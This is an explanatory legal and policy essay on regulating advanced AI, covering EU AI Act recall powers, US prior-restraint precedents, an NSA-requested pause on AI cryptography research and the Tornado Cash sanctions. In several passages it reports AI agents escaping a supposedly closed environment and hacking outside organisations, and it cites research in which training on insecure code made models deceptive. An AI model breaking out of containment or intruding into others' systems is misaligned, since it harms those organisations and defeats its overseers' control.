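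In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a narrower limit on state AI laws in a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar state laws on the development of AI models for three years and set some federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act are all aimed at model developers, so the draft could block all three. If Congress enacted it in 2027, states might not be able to enforce such laws or revive SB 1047's release ban until 2030.

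Congress had not enacted any such override by early December 2026, and the state laws remained in place. The Democratic majorities that take over in January are unlikely to preempt them without substantial federal rules in return. But Trump could veto those rules, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration to accept only light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that prospect. If Congress and Trump can't agree, the states will keep their laws.

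## The European Union's power to withdraw a model from the market

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market and fine a developer who refuses. The surviving American state laws give officials no such power. The Act doesn't ban AGI or require a licence to build it.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

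The power applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set a rough minimum of 10^23 operations of training compute for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Act calls a developer who puts such a model on the market its provider. Every provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains.

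The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model reaches this threshold. Because compute is a crude proxy for danger, the provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of users (WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)).

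Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A separate list in Article 5 bans particular uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour or scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. An amendment added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Building AGI is not on the list, so a company could lawfully build a superintelligence if it met its duties on systemic risk, though it might be unable to meet them for such a system.

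### The open-source exemption

A developer can avoid some of the basic duties by publishing a model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture and information on how to use it. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the guidelines also rule out monetisation. The developer can keep the training data and training code private.

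A developer who meets these conditions doesn't have to write the documentation for regulators and other companies or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which makes sense because nobody can tell from the weights whose work the model was trained on.

Even these lighter rules worry some academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who post models alongside their papers may become liable under the Act, despite its stated aim of not interfering with science. The worry seems somewhat overstated for general-purpose models, because the exemption removes most of the paperwork and few university groups can afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

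The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Publishing weights lets outsiders examine the model, but it doesn't show whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities or did anything about them. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, also notes that compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source release, so the Commission should hear about such models early.

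Suppose that a small company plans an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.08 × 10^25

The company can do this calculation before training begins, so it should notify the Commission then. It also loses the exemption and takes on the Article 55 duties. Reducing the risk would be the hardest of these duties to meet, because the company would lose control of the model on release.

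If the company stopped at 41 trillion tokens, its training compute would total 9.84 × 10^24 floating-point operations and it would keep the exemption, although its model would be hardly any safer. The Act also counts fine-tuning before release, so fine-tuning that used another 2 percent would bring the total to about 1.004 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

The company could instead exceed the threshold and contest the presumption. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In late 2026, a model trained with so little compute would probably be well behind them, so the company would have a reasonable case.

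### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would normally start by asking for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says the request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for misleading answers. If the documents don't settle whether the provider is complying, officials can evaluate the model themselves. They can also evaluate it to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that they can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

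According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with the basic duties, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The only stated condition for the last three measures is that they be "necessary and appropriate". On its face, the article doesn't require an evaluation first or limit recalls to models above 10^25 operations. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably want strong evidence before upholding a recall.

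Officials may hold talks with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. The provider could not then drop it at will, the way a company can drop a voluntary pledge.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The same limits apply to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access for an evaluation.

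A fine may not be enough to make a large company withdraw a profitable model. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU, and a quarter of that EU revenue is profit. Leaving the market would cost it €1 billion a year, while the largest possible fine would be €600 million. The company might still comply, since the Commission could presumably fine it again and customers might leave. If it also sells a chatbot or other product built on its own model, Article 75 gives the AI Office a market regulator's powers over that product, including the power to stop sales if the product breaks the Act.

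### The first months of enforcement

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found that the delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Articles 91 or 93. A week earlier, the Commission had adopted detailed procedural rules for enforcing the Act against these models, according to the law firm Sorainen.

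| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those models |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on sexually abusive AI content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Postponed rules for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Postponed rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

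The 2027 deadline in Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* matters for older open models. Meta, for example, has until then to make Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

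On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers.

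It may also lack the staff to use them often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can send letters to a dozen well-known companies, but it would struggle to evaluate many models at once.

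### Weights that people have already downloaded

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

If the same meanings carry over to models, the developer of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal by deleting the files from its site and its Hugging Face page. A recall would require it to retrieve or disable copies on other people's computers, which it can't do. The Commission could perhaps ask it to publish a warning and urge users to delete their copies. The Commission probably couldn't fine the developer for failing to do more, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence.

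The definitions leave out many of the people who hold copies. In the text that SpringLex reproduces, "deployer" excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall would not cover a hobbyist's copy at home. People who repost the weights may not be covered either. Article 93 applies to providers, and a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and first supplies it in the EU. Someone who later uploads an unaltered copy has done neither. The guidelines' one-third rule for modified models would not cover that person either, because reposting uses no training compute.

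Because the provider must notify the Commission, the Commission at least has a chance to ask questions before release, although the provider doesn't have to wait for permission.

### Providers outside the EU

According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the rules apply to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The law firm Freshfields explains that this includes offering a model free through a public repository, provided that it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The company Moonshot would almost certainly meet that condition when it uploads weights to Hugging Face. A group of volunteers with nothing to sell could argue that it doesn't meet the condition. If that argument succeeded, the rules for providers would not apply to the group, however dangerous its model was.

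A foreign developer can also become a provider through a customer. If an American company supplies a model in the United States to a business that builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe, the American company is generally the model's provider. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, the company can avoid this by clearly excluding such use, in which case the customer becomes the provider. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts.

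That advice suits a company that sells access and can refuse European customers. An open-weight developer can exclude Europeans in its licence, but they will still be able to download the file. The developer would also lose the open-source exemption, since the licence would no longer let everyone use the model, though a developer outside the Act doesn't need the exemption.

Foreign providers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact. Collecting a fine from a company with no European property would be much harder. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would also leave it available everywhere else. That is reasonable for consumer protection but does little about dangers that cross borders.

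### Models that never leave the company

Lawyers disagree most about models that a developer uses only internally. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

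Weil says the Act generally doesn't cover internal use that meets those two conditions. Relying on that is risky for a leading laboratory, because the Commission, in its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), denied the exception to models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety lab Apollo Research, examines four readings that would bring internal use within the Act, and treats the exception for scientific research as an especially complex obstacle.

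Courts can use recitals to interpret the law but not to extend it beyond its articles, and the articles contain a geographical limit. Under them, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", in SpringLex's wording. An American company could therefore argue that a model running in California for staff in California never entered the EU. That argument would be weaker if engineers in a European office also used the model.

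The July break-in at Hugging Face is a real case that raises these questions. Andrš notes that, by OpenAI's own account, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the research exemption leaves the Commission no power over such tests. Those who disagree can cite the exception for real-world testing, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed environment. The exception seems to have been written for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

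The Commission has a better argument about models that the company later releases. According to Arnold & Porter, it considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, so a provider's duties can cover events before the model's release. This argument doesn't apply to a prototype that the company never puts on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the July incident under the Act but that companies may not have to report future incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test.

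Even if the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, withdrawing it from the market would achieve nothing, because the company never put it on the market. The Commission would do better to request stronger containment under its power to demand risk reduction. It could try to stop the company from using the model altogether by calling this a recall, but the Act's definition of a recall concerns systems that a provider has made available to deployers. A court would have to accept that the definition also covers a model used only by the company that developed it.

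## Encryption code, the hydrogen bomb article and the right to publish

If Congress gave American officials a power like the European one, or banned developers from publishing weights, code or research, somebody would sue under the First Amendment. US courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or rules that stop speech before publication. In the closest precedents, the government lost a case about an encryption program and won one about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Neither ruling binds a court hearing an AI case today.

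### Snuffle and the export licence

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US export rules covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The program took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until a user supplied one.

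Bernstein wanted to publish the source code (the version of a program that people write and read), a paper on the method and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of the three, though it gave up its claim over the paper after he sued. In two 1996 rulings in his favour, a federal district court in California held first that source code is speech, and then that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department that December, and the court struck down the new rules too.

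The government appealed. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority noted that cryptographers write source code to explain a method precisely and to let colleagues test it, much as economists use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but the majority refused to accept that "even one drop" of functionality cancels the protection that expression would otherwise have.

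A licensing rule for speech can still be lawful if it has the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and the applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling. The censor must also go to court and prove the case for suppression. The Commerce Department's rules failed at least the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. They could also refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered hardly a limit.

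The Ninth Circuit majority expressed "no opinion" on whether object code, the translated version of source code that a computer runs, is speech, because Snuffle contained none and nobody had given evidence about how cryptographers use it to convey ideas. Summaries of the ruling differ on this point, and Mark and Scher write that the court denied object code was speech. The majority also stressed that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought even source code was more like conduct than speech, since most people want it only for what it does. He accepted that Bernstein might still win a narrower claim about his own academic work.

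The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its encryption rules soon afterwards, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers can still use the panel's reasoning, but the opinion isn't precedent, even in California.

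Other appeals courts left lasting rulings. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later the Second Circuit treated a program for decrypting DVDs as partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it online.

### The hydrogen bomb article

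Twenty years before the Snuffle appeal, the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case was *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Morland said all his information was already public. He and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

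The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, together with some data on nuclear materials and energy. In *'Born Classified'*, Goodale (1979) explained the government's theory that such information is secret from the start. Under this theory, officials had to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe it would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. They didn't have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it.

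Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked that neutrons released by one fission cause further fissions, a mistake nobody spotted for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, which by his count was 26 years after the first American test.

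Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In that case, he found, the history was years old, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute was involved. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to a nuclear war, after which the right to publish would no longer matter.

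This reasoning appeals to anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody, but it has no obvious limit. If a paper had a one-in-a-million chance of causing eight billion deaths, the expected toll would be 8,000. By that arithmetic, a judge could suppress almost any paper on AI, because nobody can prove that the risk is smaller than that. Warren had much firmer evidence. Everyone agreed on what a hydrogen bomb does, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist in the American bomb programme, testified that the article described the weapon's essential design.

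By June the defendants had learned that two official reports had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years. At least one of them revealed all three of the hydrogen bomb's key concepts. In the court's second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* opinion (1979), Warren ruled that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put them in the public domain. He also found new press articles on the bomb too vague to matter, and kept the injunction.

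Then another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter on how the bomb works, and the government asked the court to end the case. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, government lawyers wanted the secret court filings kept sealed because some were more sensitive than the article. No appeals court ever ruled on the restraint, which lasted six months and nineteen days according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

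The injunction bound the magazine, its staff and Morland, but it could not stop other people who had worked out the same facts from publishing them. An order against one AI laboratory would have the same weakness if several others were close to the same discovery.

### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, and to protect academic work more strongly than a company's code. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts and foundations are purely functional. They place weights among the functional parts and compare them to object code.

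That comparison helps them less than they suppose, because the Ninth Circuit panel did not decide whether object code is protected. A lawyer who followed the panel's method would ask how researchers use weights. Some study them to learn how a model works, and others download them to check a colleague's results. *Bernstein* lacked expert evidence of that kind about object code, but an open-weight developer could easily supply it about weights. A court might then give weights more protection when a university posts them with a paper than when a company selling a product releases the same file.

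Mark and Scher acknowledge a broader argument against regulation, that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the government can't restrict what the model does without restricting what people can say with it. They reply that a law can target conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and that preventing this is unlike the political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in training. In experiments they cite, training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects, so a safety requirement could also change a model's speech in unintended ways.

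They also expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's own protected speech, without giving the model any rights. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The judge did let the company, which a mother was suing over her son's death, invoke its users' right to receive the output.

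Even if model weights are speech, their publisher can still lose in court. Judges have let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, and have refused to suspend limits on files for 3D-printing guns. The outcome therefore depends largely on the kind of restraint and the legal test that applies to it.

### The tests for secrecy and for release

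| Measure | Likely category | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy for AI research | Classic prior restraint | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Approval of a release, based partly on what the model says | Administrative prior restraint, based on content | Procedural safeguards, and a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
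| Approval of a release, whatever the model says | Administrative prior restraint, neutral as to content | A rule substantially related to an important interest |

The wording of the first test comes from a concurring opinion by two justices in the Pentagon Papers case. The government would find that test very hard to meet for most AI research. A paper that made training 10 percent cheaper might bring a disaster closer, but the damage would be neither direct nor immediate, because other people would first have to use the method, buy chips and build a dangerous model. The government would have a much stronger case against a tested recipe for removing a model's safeguards and obtaining a pathogen.

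Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause destruction comparable to the bomb's, and that a secrecy law would need provisions to justify its restraints on publication. Congress could limit the law to a few kinds of results and require officials to explain how publication would lead to harm and to present the evidence to a judge in a closed hearing. A statute that made all research on advanced AI secret would be simpler, but it would probably cover university textbooks.

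The Atomic Energy Act is their model for such a law because it also covers private and academic research. In 1954, Congress revised the Act to let scientists share restricted data with industry and to let officials declassify data that posed no "undue risk". Courts have rarely tested the Act, partly because a public trial over a secret can reveal more of the secret. Prosecutors usually charge leakers under the Espionage Act instead.

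Mark and Scher note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no private group is publicly known to have one. Secrecy doesn't fully explain this, since a bomb also needs materials that are very hard to get. Someone who learns a secret AI method may already own a computer to try it on, although training a leading model still takes thousands of chips.

Requiring approval for releases is easier to defend. Mark and Scher want the law to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let developers go to court and make the government justify a refusal. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would need all of these safeguards if a court treated the charters as a restraint on speech. A compulsory version of the June 2026 framework would not meet the requirement for clear standards as long as officials kept its terms secret.

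A content-neutral rule may not need some of these safeguards. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a city requiring permits for large park events didn't have to follow the *Freedman* procedures. A test of whether a model resists being shut down might count as neutral, even though testers judge the result partly by reading text. But testing whether the model gives instructions for making a virus depends on content, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to prepare for the stricter standard.

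To show that the government can meet it, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open model would likewise save terrorists effort. The analogy is imperfect, because the ban in *Holder* covered help coordinated with known organisations, while a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone. But the case suggests that a court would accept some uncertainty about future harm.

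The Supreme Court also deferred to the government in January 2025, when it upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, treated it as content-neutral and accepted the government's concern that China could collect Americans' data. A law restricting the release of model weights would have a fair chance of being upheld if Congress based it on similar evidence about misuse. Thorlin is more pessimistic and thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate open weights.

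A limit on training should be even easier to defend. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on development could come close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects that development. But the panel in *Bernstein* noted that a city may require building permits, even from a newspaper that wants a printing plant, because such a general rule gives officials little opportunity to censor. A cap of 10^25 operations works in much the same way, since it applies regardless of what the model will write.

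The panel assumed that the government could separately control encryption devices and object code, but the regulations mixed these with source code so thoroughly that the judges upheld an order against the whole scheme. To protect a training limit from a similar outcome, Congress could put it in a different section from any rule on weights or research and add a clause stating that each survives if a court strikes down the others.

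### Authority, speed and due process

No existing agency has clear power to approve models or classify AI research, according to Mark and Scher. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a licensing system would surely count as such a question. The Defense Production Act, which an earlier executive order on AI relied on, is a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

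An agency with the power might still be too slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. By the estimates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 2 to 15 in that time, so a compute threshold could be badly out of date before it applied.

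Agencies need a separate approval to collect information from companies. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 with the final review included. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a court accepted this for a rule on pilots who posed a security risk. But a judge overturned the federal mask mandate for transport after finding that officials had misused the same exception, so an explicit exemption would be safer.

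An agency that could make rules faster would still have to justify them. A court can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence. An agency that changed its safety tests every few months would have to explain each change and tell developers clearly what they had to pass.

Mark and Scher expect few problems with due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but want the law to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The government normally has to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away something they have a legal right to. A company with an approved model would therefore have a better claim to a hearing than one still waiting for its first approval. Congress could allow emergency suspensions followed by a prompt hearing.

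### A pause by request

In 2026 the government seems to have restrained cryptography research without any of these legal measures. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. The request reportedly came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies paused.

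*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that all three companies had paused, Anthropic as early as October. It adds that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. The NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

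Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of the most widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

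The companies' silence may have been reasonable, because delay gives engineers time to replace vulnerable systems. Both companies planned to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. But defenders also need to know what to fix. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that nobody has named the affected standards and that, without that information, rumours spread that banks and much of the internet were days from exposure. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

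A request has none of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. It sets no deadline or public standard, and if the company agrees to it, a judge has no reason to examine it. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the NSA's legal authority for restrictions unclear and reports that the restrictions would also cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research. Those academics would have trouble suing, because a private company can generally decide what its model will help with.

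They would have a better case if officials had threatened the companies. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of prior restraint, although the commission could not ban anything itself. The Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. Nobody has published evidence of a threat over cryptography. But Anthropic lost two products for more than two weeks in June after an official letter, so it might take a request seriously even if it came without a threat.

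Voluntary secrecy has worked before. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back results that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite was an excellent material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Luckily for the Americans, German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other, so a third laboratory could probably find them too.

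## Tornado Cash: sanctions and prosecutions over open-source software

In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions to stop people using Tornado Cash, open-source software that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their encryption findings because they had never published them, but Tornado Cash's developers had already published everything. By then they could no longer change or withdraw its core programs. The sanctions drove away most users for two and a half years, but the programs kept running, and prosecutors in two countries brought charges against the people who wrote them.

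### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of every payment, called a blockchain. The record shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who links an address to a person can read that person's whole payment history. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals ruling on the sanctions, describes a man who used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money.

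A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool that holds other people's deposits. The user's computer generates a secret and sends the pool a code derived from it. Later the user gives the pool a mathematical proof that they know the secret behind one of the unclaimed deposits, without revealing which one. The user also names a new address, and the pool automatically pays it. If 1,000 deposits are waiting, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money came out.

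A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and topping it up from the old address would publicly link the two. Most users therefore go through a relayer, an intermediary who submits the withdrawal and pays the fee. In an example from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the relayer keeps 0.02 ether and the user receives 0.98.

The pools are "smart contracts", programs stored on the blockchain that anyone can trigger. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers launched them in 2019 and could at first update them. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. About 7,500 computers keep Ethereum's record, so removing a pool would mean changing Ethereum itself. Some optional parts could still be changed, including a relayer register that collected fees for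 people who locked up a token called TORN.

### Sanctions on a program without an owner

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury put the Tornado Cash website and 37 smart contracts on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with them. It said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the software since 2019. The Treasury had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but Blender was a business whose operators could switch it off.

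GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took down the Tornado Cash code the same day and suspended the developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy. In September the Treasury said that Americans could still read, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored it later that month. The pools run on the blockchain, so none of this affected them.

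Six users sued the Treasury. They lost in a Texas district court in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property can be owned, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, including the North Koreans the Treasury was trying to stop, so the pools were not property.

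The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts, and the lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts money in. The appeals judges answered that a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. They also rejected the idea that the pools were services, reasoning that a program that runs without human effort is closer to a tool.

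The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation, and their reasoning does not protect programs that somebody can still change. They also suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law. A ban on dangerous AI could avoid the ownership question by forbidding people to publish, keep or run a model's weights, whoever owns them.

Even under the old law, the court's reasoning applies poorly to model weights, because a copy on someone's disk has an obvious owner, who can delete it or refuse to share it. The developer of a sanctioned model would probably do better to invoke the law's exemption for informational materials.

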